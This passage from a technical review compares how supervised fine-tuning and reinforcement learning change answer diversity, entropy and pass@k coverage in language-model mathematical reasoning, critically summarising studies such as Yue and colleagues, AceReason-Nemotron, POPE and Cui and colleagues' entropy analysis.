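Reinforcement learning made Think's answers slightly more diverse and Instruct's slightly less. The researchers' explanation is that Think's diversity was already as low as it could go, so exploration could only increase it, while Instruct still had some diversity to lose. If so, reinforcement learning might restore some of the diversity lost in SFT.

The evidence for this is weak. The two models entered reinforcement learning with almost the same diversity. Think had 34% of the base model's diversity and Instruct had 39%. About half of Instruct's average loss came from one benchmark, GSM8K, where the score fell by 37% of the base model's level. On the other 14 tasks, the average loss was about 2%. With one run per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

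On the six tasks where reinforcement learning raised Think's diversity most, it restored what DPO had removed but almost none of what SFT had removed. The final score on each was within 0.013 of the score after SFT. On HumanEval, for example, the score was 0.411 for the base model, 0.109 after SFT, 0.081 after DPO and 0.117 after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K and algebra, reinforcement learning had almost no effect on diversity.

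The researchers also suggest that GRPO without a KL penalty lets a model rediscover rewarded answers that earlier stages suppressed. Both lineages trained without the penalty, so its absence can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. In the bandit that Dang and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the penalty preserves a variety of strategies. Testing the suggestion would require two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without.

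Further SFT restored far more diversity than reinforcement learning did. Instruct's SFT started from Think's less diverse checkpoint, and its broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Among correct algebra answers, diversity rose from 0.051 to 0.110, close to the base model's 0.119. Instruct writes its working into the answer while Think leaves it in the trace, but this doesn't explain the whole increase, since Think's SFT checkpoint scored only 0.058 when it answered without a trace. However, accuracy on algebra fell from 76% to 56%.

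These results measure variety in the final answers, not in the reasoning itself. A Think rollout consists mostly of its trace, and the model might try several approaches there before writing up the same short answer each time. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how widely the model explores during reinforcement learning.

### Neglected patterns and forgotten knowledge

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether SFT reduces output diversity in models from different developers. They fine-tuned six models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses, and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between those responses, so a higher score means less diversity. The last column gives the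 result with TOFU, a loss function they designed to preserve diversity.

| Model | Story endings: base | Story endings: ordinary SFT | Short questions: base | Short questions: ordinary SFT | Short questions: TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
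| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

Ordinary SFT increased the overlap in every case except Qwen-3-8B on story endings. That model had already been through other training and produced step-by-step reasoning even when asked to continue a story. The increase appeared after one epoch, so repeated passes over the same answers can't be the cause. However, the base models' overlap was lower partly because their responses were less coherent. They also received lower quality scores, and incoherent responses rarely overlap.

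Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes of diversity loss. A model trained on a small dataset may learn the dataset's common patterns and neglect the rare ones (ignorance). It may also lose some of the variety it learned in pretraining (forgetting). TOFU (Tempered Focal loss) combines an existing remedy for each.

Against forgetting, it uses GEM, the loss that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM changes the ordinary gradient, π − e, by replacing the model's distribution π with a sharper version, π_β, which is the softmax of the logits divided by a number β below 1. The sharper distribution gets close to the one-hot vector e sooner, so the push against the alternatives weakens while they still have some probability. Against ignorance, TOFU borrows a weight from focal loss, a method from computer vision for data with rare categories. If p is the probability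 of the demonstrated token, the full gradient is

gradient = g(p) · (π_β − e), with g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

With TOFU's settings of β = 0.8 and γ = 3, the weight g is 1.29 at p = 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model still gives low probability. If the model gives the demonstrated token 90% and a single alternative 10%, ordinary SFT lowers the alternative's logit in proportion to 0.1, and TOFU lowers it in proportion to 0.0002, over 400 times less.

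In Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests, GEM and focal loss each gave more varied responses than ordinary SFT, and TOFU gave the most varied of the three, usually with a small loss of quality. They take this as support for both causes. But both remedies also stop the model from becoming overconfident, which might explain the added variety even if neither cause is real. TOFU models scored about the same as ordinary SFT models on two tests of factual knowledge, so there is no sign that they forgot fewer facts. Alpaca's responses may also simply be less varied than the pretraining text, in which case even a model that learned them perfectly would give less varied responses.

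For mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models on 100,000 worked solutions. With 16 tries per problem, TOFU had higher coverage than ordinary SFT in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 8 points, although average accuracy usually fell. But they sampled from the ordinary models at temperature 1.0 and from the TOFU models at 0.3, because TOFU's results were unstable at 1.0. A fair comparison would have tuned the temperature for both methods. They did not run reinforcement learning afterwards, and they leave its outcome as an open question.

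### What pass@k leaves out

Coverage and diversity can move in opposite directions, as the Olmo models' results on MATH algebra show.

| Model | Diversity of meaning | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.146 | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Think after SFT | 0.054 | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| Think, final | 0.062 | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.132 | 56.2% | 83.2% |
| Instruct, final | 0.057 | 70.8% | 81.2% |

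SFT removed more than 60% of Think's semantic diversity, yet the model solved slightly more problems within 16 tries than the base model. Instruct had the highest coverage right after SFT, when its answers were almost as varied as the base model's, and lost only 2 points of coverage by the end of training.

A model can also lose a method without its pass@k changing. Suppose it solves an equation by factoring in 30% of its tries and by the quadratic formula in another 30%, and fails in the rest. After training, it factors correctly in 60% of its tries and never uses the formula. Its chance of success is still 60%, so its pass@8 stays at 99.9%.

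GRPO's reward signal on that equation wouldn't change either, because the chance of a group with mixed results depends on the same 60%. The lost method matters on problems where factoring fails and the formula would have worked. Pass@k can detect the loss only if the test includes such problems and the model gets enough tries.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in three ways. The first is GRPO on 1,500 GSM8K problems. The second is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes eight solutions to a problem and then receives SFT on the shortest correct one. The third adds a KL penalty to this fine-tuning. Each method is run with three random seeds and tested on 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 samples per problem.

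| Training | Change in token entropy | Change in different answers per problem | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.055 | −1.30 | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Rejection sampling | +0.028 | +0.56 | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| Rejection sampling with KL penalty | +0.032 | +0.52 | 57.4% | 90.8% | 96.7% |

GRPO made the outputs less varied in every run, and fine-tuning made them more varied, but pass@8 and pass@32 were nearly the same across methods. With so few problems, a difference of less than 2 or 3 points could have gone undetected. The gap between pass@8 and pass@1 was smaller for GRPO (28 points) than for the others (about 34), but only because GRPO's pass@1 was higher.

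Rath and colleagues reduced the effect of accuracy on these counts by comparing equal numbers of wrong answers from each model. The difference in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%, so most of the difference in the raw counts came from accuracy. GRPO's correct solutions, however, had 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences, and 14% fewer when all the texts had the same maximum length. This comparison covers only two of the three seeds, and it measures wording. Two solutions may use the same method in different words, so this result isn't direct evidence that GRPO removed ways of solving a problem.

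They then tested the models on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, where even 16 tries solved fewer than 67%. GRPO did better than fine-tuning with one or two tries, and there was no clear difference from four tries onwards. But the untrained starting model scored higher than all the trained models at every number of tries, so GRPO's lead over fine-tuning is not evidence that it improved the model's ability on hard problems. The fine-tuned models were significantly worse than the starting model with up to four tries, by 3 to 3.5 points, while GRPO's deficit was within the margin of error.

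## When fine-tuning widens what a model can reach

Rath and colleagues drew at most 32 samples per problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 and found much larger differences. Reinforcement learning often reduced coverage even in models without prior SFT, while SFT on a stronger model's reasoning traces raised it.

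The mathematics experiments mostly used models that Zeng and colleagues had released: Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, each trained with GRPO directly from the base model. With one try per problem, the trained models did better on all six benchmarks. But the base models gained more from additional tries and overtook them at between tens and hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The base model eventually caught up even on AIME 2024, where reinforcement learning had given a lead of nearly 30 points.

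Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 difficult Omni-MATH problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The results show how the loss develops.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
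| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 tries. On MATH-500 the loss was only about four problems, and at 150 steps the trained model was still ahead of the base model. Models trained with five other reinforcement-learning algorithms also scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 tries. The paper's claim that base models consistently solve more problems when given many tries is therefore too strong.

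Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18 of the 30 in AIME 2024. The base model still overtook the trained one. They also read its correct solutions to the hardest of these problems and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

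These results conflict with Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning sharpens a model only when it follows SFT, because here it reduced coverage without any SFT. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage, however. In Zeng and colleagues' run, Mistral-24B improved at every k up to 128.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this required a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty preserves variety in the bandit that Dang and colleagues analysed. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128, but that run stopped after 220 steps, so the gain may be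 due only to shorter training.

### Traces from a stronger model

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues compared the distilled model with its base model and with a version of that base model trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model had gained coverage, with pass@k well above the base model's at every k they plotted.

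Their explanation is that there are so many possible texts that a rollout to which the base model assigns very low probability is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so reinforcement learning stays close to what the model already does. A teacher's trace can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, and cross-entropy corrects the student most strongly at those steps. The loss can therefore teach the model a method it would not have found by itself, even though it also suppresses good alternatives.

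This comparison involves one distilled 7-billion-parameter model, whose training data DeepSeek had already chosen. It shows that SFT can widen coverage considerably, but not which property of the traces was responsible.

### Counting distinct lines of reasoning

A model's pass@k could rise because it has learned new methods or because it uses old ones more reliably. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared the reasoning of base models, models trained only by reinforcement learning, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and distilled models with further reinforcement learning. The main comparison covers three model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

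For each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, they sampled 256 responses from every model and separated the correct from the incorrect. They then scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100, based on the short sequences of characters the two responses shared. A clustering algorithm started with each response in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups that were most similar on average, until no two groups had an average similarity of 60 or more. They used the number of remaining groups to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning the model used.

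SFT increased the number of distinct correct lines and left many incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of incorrect lines, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. It usually reduced the number of correct lines too, which fits the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and gained distinct correct lines.

These counts depend on accuracy. If a base model solves a problem in 5 of 256 tries, it can have at most 5 distinct correct responses, while a distilled model that solves it 150 times can have up to 150. Part of the increase after SFT may therefore come from having more correct responses to group. The fall after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because the model produced fewer distinct correct responses even though it had more correct responses overall. The method also measures differences in wording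 rather than in approach.

The distilled models could also use 16,000 tokens, while two of the three base models couldn't process more than 4,096, so a base model might have run out of tokens on a problem it could otherwise have solved. According to Matsutani and colleagues, however, the code that Yue and colleagues published limited every model to 4,096 tokens. That limit hurts models that write long traces most, so the distilled model's advantage in the earlier comparison was probably larger than it appeared.

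DeepSeek's training data contained several responses to each problem, which might have taught the models to vary their reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on s1K-1.1 with one response per problem. They report the same pattern, so SFT doesn't seem to need several responses per problem to add correct lines of reasoning.

This may not contradict the sharp fall in diversity that SFT caused in Olmo 3 Think, because the Olmo study compared only the final answers, while Matsutani and colleagues compared everything the model wrote, including the trace. Nobody has applied both measurements to the same models.

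### How models reuse reasoning steps

Matsutani and colleagues also converted each sentence in the responses into a vector that represents its meaning, then sorted the sentences from all four kinds of model into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster represents one kind of step, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. A response is then a path from cluster to cluster, and the 256 paths for a problem form a graph.

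They ranked the clusters by how often a model visited them. The frequencies fell roughly exponentially with rank:

frequency at rank R ∝ 10^(−βR).

A larger β means the model relies on fewer kinds of step. Reinforcement learning made β about 2.5 times as large, and SFT reduced it to about a third. For example, if a base model's frequencies fell tenfold over 500 ranks, they would fall tenfold over 200 ranks after reinforcement learning and over 1,500 after SFT. The same pattern appeared in two measures of how well connected the clusters were, and also on programming problems.

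Response length probably accounts for some of this, because distilled models write much longer responses and a longer text has more room for unusual steps. Comparing passages of equal length would show how much of the difference remains. Matsutani and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the distance measure and the model that produced the vectors, but those checks don't address length.

SFT and reinforcement learning both made loops in the graph more frequent, meaning that the model returned more often to an earlier kind of step. Matsutani and colleagues interpret the loops added by reinforcement learning as backtracking and verification. Either stage can apparently produce these behaviors, but the distilled models were far more accurate than the models trained only by reinforcement learning, so loops alone don't explain performance.

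### More prompts, more responses and more epochs

If long traces add useful reasoning, a larger fine-tuning set might prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, at a much larger scale than most of the experiments that found narrowing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and programming traces from DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples.

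The first four datasets added new prompts with one response each, and later ones also added more responses to each prompt. Accuracy rose with both kinds of addition. Between the last two datasets, the number of prompts stayed about the same while the number of responses per prompt nearly doubled, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

To compare the two kinds of growth, Liu, Yang and colleagues fitted the equation

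accuracy = a · log₂(prompts) + b · log₂(responses per prompt) + c.

After scaling both inputs to the same spread, they obtained a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, and concluded that new prompts help more than new responses. The fit is close (R² = 0.989), but it estimates three parameters from only seven datasets. The numbers of prompts and responses also grew together in some of these datasets, so the evidence for this ranking is weak. The evidence that each kind of growth helps is much stronger.

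Accuracy kept improving for about five epochs and then levelled off. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that some overfitting helps with long traces because the model is trained and used under different conditions. During SFT it always continues correct text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. They didn't run reinforcement learning from each epoch, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fifth epoch also gives the best starting point.

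### Whether stronger fine-tuned models stay ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to three distilled models that shared a base model. One was fine-tuned on their fifth SFT dataset, one on their seventh and largest, and the third was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, with 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, and gradually raised the maximum response length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

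The strongest model stayed ahead, but the others caught up considerably. On AIME 2024, the gap between the seventh- and fifth-dataset models shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. The fifth-dataset model and DeepSeek's model started and finished close together. On AIME 2025, a large gap remained between DeepSeek's model and the seventh-dataset model.

Kang and colleagues found cases where the model with lower SFT accuracy had higher accuracy after RL. The two results are compatible, because some of the stronger SFT models in Kang's study owed their accuracy to repeated training on a small set or to short, easy solutions, while Liu, Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by adding new problems and solutions. SFT accuracy seems to be a better guide to accuracy after RL when it comes from more data rather than more repetition, although no experiment has compared the two directly at this scale.

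Reinforcement learning also raised pass@k in their final model, even at 128 tries:

- **AIME 2025:** the gain fell from 8.3 points at 8 tries to 1.2 points at 128.
- **LiveCodeBench v6 (programming):** the gain was still about 5 points at 128 tries.

On each of two versions of LiveCodeBench, the final model solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed in all 128 attempts. The SFT model might have solved some of these with more attempts, since a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 128 attempts about 28% of the time. But the final model also had a higher pass@128, so it gained more problems than it lost. So reinforcement learning after SFT doesn't have to reduce coverage, though the results of Yue and colleagues and of Bansal and colleagues might suggest that it does.

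Intermediate scores can also be misleading. Early in training, during the stage with an 8,000-token limit, accuracy on AIME 2025 first fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. The next stage raised it to 56.7%, while a run that skipped the 8,000-token stage reached only 51.8%. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the model learned under the limit to reason more concisely than DeepSeek-R1, whose traces may be too long and complex for a small model to imitate well.

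### Choosing the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning can make a low-entropy SFT model's rollouts more varied. Liu, Yang and colleagues tried three temperatures in the second stage of training, starting from the same model for each. They measured entropy after applying the temperature, and tested all the trained models at a temperature of 0.6.

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 after RL | AIME 2025 after RL | LiveCodeBench v6 after RL |
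|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | about 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.4 | about 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 45.7% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little and improved least. At 1.0, entropy started highest, but early rewards were 3 to 4% lower than at 0.85, and entropy then fell. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the lower rewards pushed the model towards its safest answers. Their rule of thumb, based on several trials, is to choose a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3.

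Comparing the runs at temperatures 0.6 and 0.85 helps separate the effect of lost diversity from that of lost knowledge, which are usually confounded. Both runs started from the same weights, so they had the same knowledge, skills and degree of overfitting. Their accuracy before the second stage of training was probably similar too, since the original SFT model scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 at both temperatures. The run at 0.85, which had more varied rollouts, finished 3.0 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.4 points higher on AIME 2025. This supports the second claim, that narrow sampling holds reinforcement learning back.

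However, each setting had only one reported run, and the runs used different temperatures throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow start. The low entropy at a temperature of 0.6 came from the sampling setting, so it isn't evidence that SFT had removed useful solutions. The entropy target of 0.3 may not carry over to other models, because long traces contain many predictable tokens that lower the average entropy. On AIME 2025, temperatures of 0.85 and 1.0 gave practically the same score.

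### A few traces for problems the model can't solve

A higher temperature won't help much when a model has almost no chance of sampling a correct solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use SFT for exactly these problems. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 training problems, with three random seeds. This gives an estimate of how many tries it needs to solve each one.
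2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student solves only after more than 32 tries or not at all. The student receives SFT on these solutions.
3. GRPO trains the student on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

After three rounds, each student has seen at most 103 teacher solutions. Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The table gives the average pass@256 over the three benchmarks, calculated from the scores they published.

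| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of RLVR varied widely by model, with a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 for Llama.

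The title attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, but every round also included SFT on a teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues didn't test the SFT step alone or the curriculum without it. Their results are evidence that combining a small amount of targeted SFT with reinforcement learning can widen coverage. They don't refute the argument by Yue and colleagues, who had already suggested that distillation could give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

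Cai and colleagues think the demonstrations help because they turn groups of all-wrong answers into mixed ones, which give GRPO a gradient. If a model fails 256 independent attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%, so without the demonstrations most of its groups for that problem would be all wrong. The number of unsolved training problems did fall for the three Qwen models for which the paper gives counts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 113 to 41 after the first round and was 45 after the third.

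Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, though. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one try. Liu, Yang and colleagues list a score of 92.8% for the similar DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The tests by Cai and colleagues may have cut off long responses or failed to recognise some answers. In that case, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the length limit or to present answers in a form the tests recognise, which wouldn't require new reasoning.

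### Why some fine-tuning narrows and some widens

Experiments that found harm from SFT differ in at least four ways from those that found gains, and researchers have tested only some of these differences separately.

| Difference | Where SFT did harm | Where SFT helped | Direct test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many epochs on a small set | Up to six epochs on a very large set | Yes, on small sets |
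| Ability before SFT | The model could already learn from rewards | The model seldom or never succeeded | Yes, in small models |
| Kind of solution | Short worked solutions | Long reasoning traces | Only together with difficulty |
| Teacher | People or ordinary solution collections | A much stronger reasoning model | No |

The evidence on repetition is the most direct, because several experiments, such as those by Dang and colleagues and in *When RL Fails after SFT*, varied little except the number of epochs. But the number of epochs that causes harm depends on the data. Five epochs over 2.2 million examples give a model much less opportunity to memorise each example than Cobbe and colleagues' 100 epochs over 7,500. Repetition also can't explain the early damage in the Mistral-24B runs.

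A difference in prior ability fits those runs better. Bansal and colleagues varied prior ability directly by using different pretraining checkpoints, and Cheng and colleagues did so by teaching the component skills for different lengths of time. In both studies, SFT helped as long as the model lacked what the problems required. Both used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters for these comparisons, so the point at which SFT stops being useful could differ in larger models.

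It is less certain that long traces matter, because Kang and colleagues compared short and long solutions to problems that also differed in difficulty. A cleaner test would compare short and long solutions to the same problems.

The separate effect of the teacher's strength remains untested. Yue, Matsutani, Liu, Yang and their colleagues all used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which supplied both stronger reasoning and longer solutions. To separate the two, researchers could have a strong and a weak teacher write correct solutions of similar length to the same problems, fine-tune one copy of a base model on each set, and measure pass@k before and after identical reinforcement learning.

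## Entropy collapse on hard problems, and entropy bonuses

Cai and colleagues used SFT on a teacher's solutions to help their models with problems the models almost never solved. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) also tried SFT on such problems in *POPE*, but it didn't help their model.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, and 256 hard mathematics problems with reference solutions. A problem was included only if the model failed all 128 attempts at it, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. In a later test, the model solved 7.4% of these problems within 16 attempts, so its chances on them were tiny but not all zero.

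To prepare the model for reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues built SFT examples that began with a short piece of the reference solution and continued with the model's own reasoning. They kept only continuations that reached the correct answer, then ran GRPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint with eight rollouts per problem. Token entropy collapsed and stayed low throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved a clearly smaller share of the hard problems than one trained with POPE, the method they propose. It solved hardly more than a model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT.

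Their explanation is that correct solutions to hard problems are among the model's least likely outputs. Once entropy has collapsed, most rollouts start nearly the same way, so the model rarely tries another approach and the updates keep reinforcing the same openings.

But POPE also gives the model hints during training, so the gap between the two methods doesn't measure the effect of low entropy. Comparing reinforcement learning with and without SFT is fairer, and those results were about equal. SFT lowered entropy, but this experiment doesn't show that the lower entropy made reinforcement learning worse.

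High entropy after SFT wasn't useful either. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on complete reference solutions for several epochs, the model memorised them and its entropy fell. When they stopped early, entropy was high, but the model couldn't reliably write in either its own style or the solutions' style.

### Hints instead of demonstrations

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) puts the beginning of a reference solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue from there. GRPO then trains the model only on its continuation.

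For each problem, Qu and colleagues tested hints of a few lengths and used the shortest that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a hint of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contained a hint, and the other half were the same problems without one. The table shows results without hints, on the training problems and on HMMT 2025, a difficult student competition.

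| Training | Hard problems pass@1 | Hard problems pass@16 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| RL without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| SFT on short openings and the model's own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

The paper first describes both SFT methods as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but later presents reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model as a further experiment. The last two rows may therefore describe the models before reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about how SFT affects it.

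Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@16 on the hard problems from 7% to 33%, so it could learn even from very rare successes. Hints raised pass@16 by almost 10 more points.

Qu and colleagues suggest an explanation for why practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them. In their account, a hint takes the model to a point from which it can sometimes finish the problem, and reinforcement learning makes it better at finishing from there. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so they also practise from points close to the start of the problem. Without a hint, the model only needs to reach one of these points to have a good chance of success.

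In a test of this explanation, the model was told not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as predicted.

Hints also helped when the training set included easier problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems to ordinary reinforcement learning reduced pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%, but with hints, pass@1 was 14.0% even with the easy problems included. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards at the expense of problems where it earns none. In a related experiment with 256 easy problems, progress on the hard problems stalled even though entropy stayed stable or fell only slightly.

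### Why low entropy slows learning

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analysed how reinforcement learning changes entropy in a simplified model where every token has its own adjustable logit. On average, one update changes the logit of token a by

Δz(a) = η · π(a) · A(a),

where η is the learning rate, π(a) the token's probability and A(a) its advantage. The probability appears in the formula because the model can learn only from tokens it samples. If two tokens are equally good but one has a probability of 10% and the other 0.1%, the rarer one's logit rises a hundred times more slowly. A given rise in a logit also adds less to a small probability than to a moderate one, so at first the rarer token's probability grows about ten thousand times more slowly.

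The same analysis shows when entropy falls. The change after one update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a)),

where the covariance is positive if the update favours tokens that are already likely. Suppose that a model chooses one method with probability 90% and another with 10%. If only the first method works, training makes it still more likely and entropy falls. If only the second works, training moves probability towards it and entropy rises.

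A capable model's most probable answer is usually right, so entropy mostly falls. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that it stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easy problems than for hard ones, where the model's most probable answers are often wrong.

Reinforcement learning settings can also cause entropy to collapse. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with one, two or four updates per batch of rollouts. With one update, entropy declined gradually and accuracy kept improving. With two or four, entropy dropped to very low values within a few training steps, and final accuracy was lower. After the first update on a batch, the policy is no longer the one that generated the rollouts, so the data are slightly off-policy. He and colleagues think this was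 the main cause of the worse results. All the runs began from the same SFT model, so differences in SFT can't explain them.

### An equation for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relationship between entropy and accuracy:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

R is the accuracy on validation problems, H is the average token entropy on training prompts, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each combination of model and training data. The tests covered 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates produced 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the fall in entropy.

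The equation was then fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used to predict accuracy over the next 200. At the last step, the average error was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Using a different reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the fitted curve.

When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. A model with starting entropy H₀ can therefore gain at most

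a · (exp(H₀) − 1).

A checkpoint with an entropy of 0.5 can gain at most 0.65a, and one with an entropy of 0.1 can gain at most 0.11a. If two checkpoints lie on the same curve, the one with less entropy already has higher accuracy, and both have the same ceiling. SFT can therefore use up entropy without lowering the ceiling. It lowers the ceiling only if it moves the model onto a worse curve, and the equation doesn't predict when that happens.

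The results in *When RL Fails after SFT* suggest that different checkpoints lie on different curves. If *a* were the same for both, the model with 2 epochs of SFT could gain about eight times as much as the one with 32, given their starting entropies. It gained only 1.6 times as much.

A good fit also doesn't prove that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. In these runs both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two adjustable numbers can often fit the relationship between them. Cui and colleagues doubt that the equation is universal, because other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

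### Higher accuracy without lower entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that accuracy can rise without a lasting fall in entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly with GRPO and adjusted the training to keep entropy near its starting level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and exceeded that of an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

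This shows that a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. It doesn't directly contradict the equation, which Cui and colleagues fitted only to runs without entropy control.

Jin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and performance on seven benchmarks. All the training was on mathematics.

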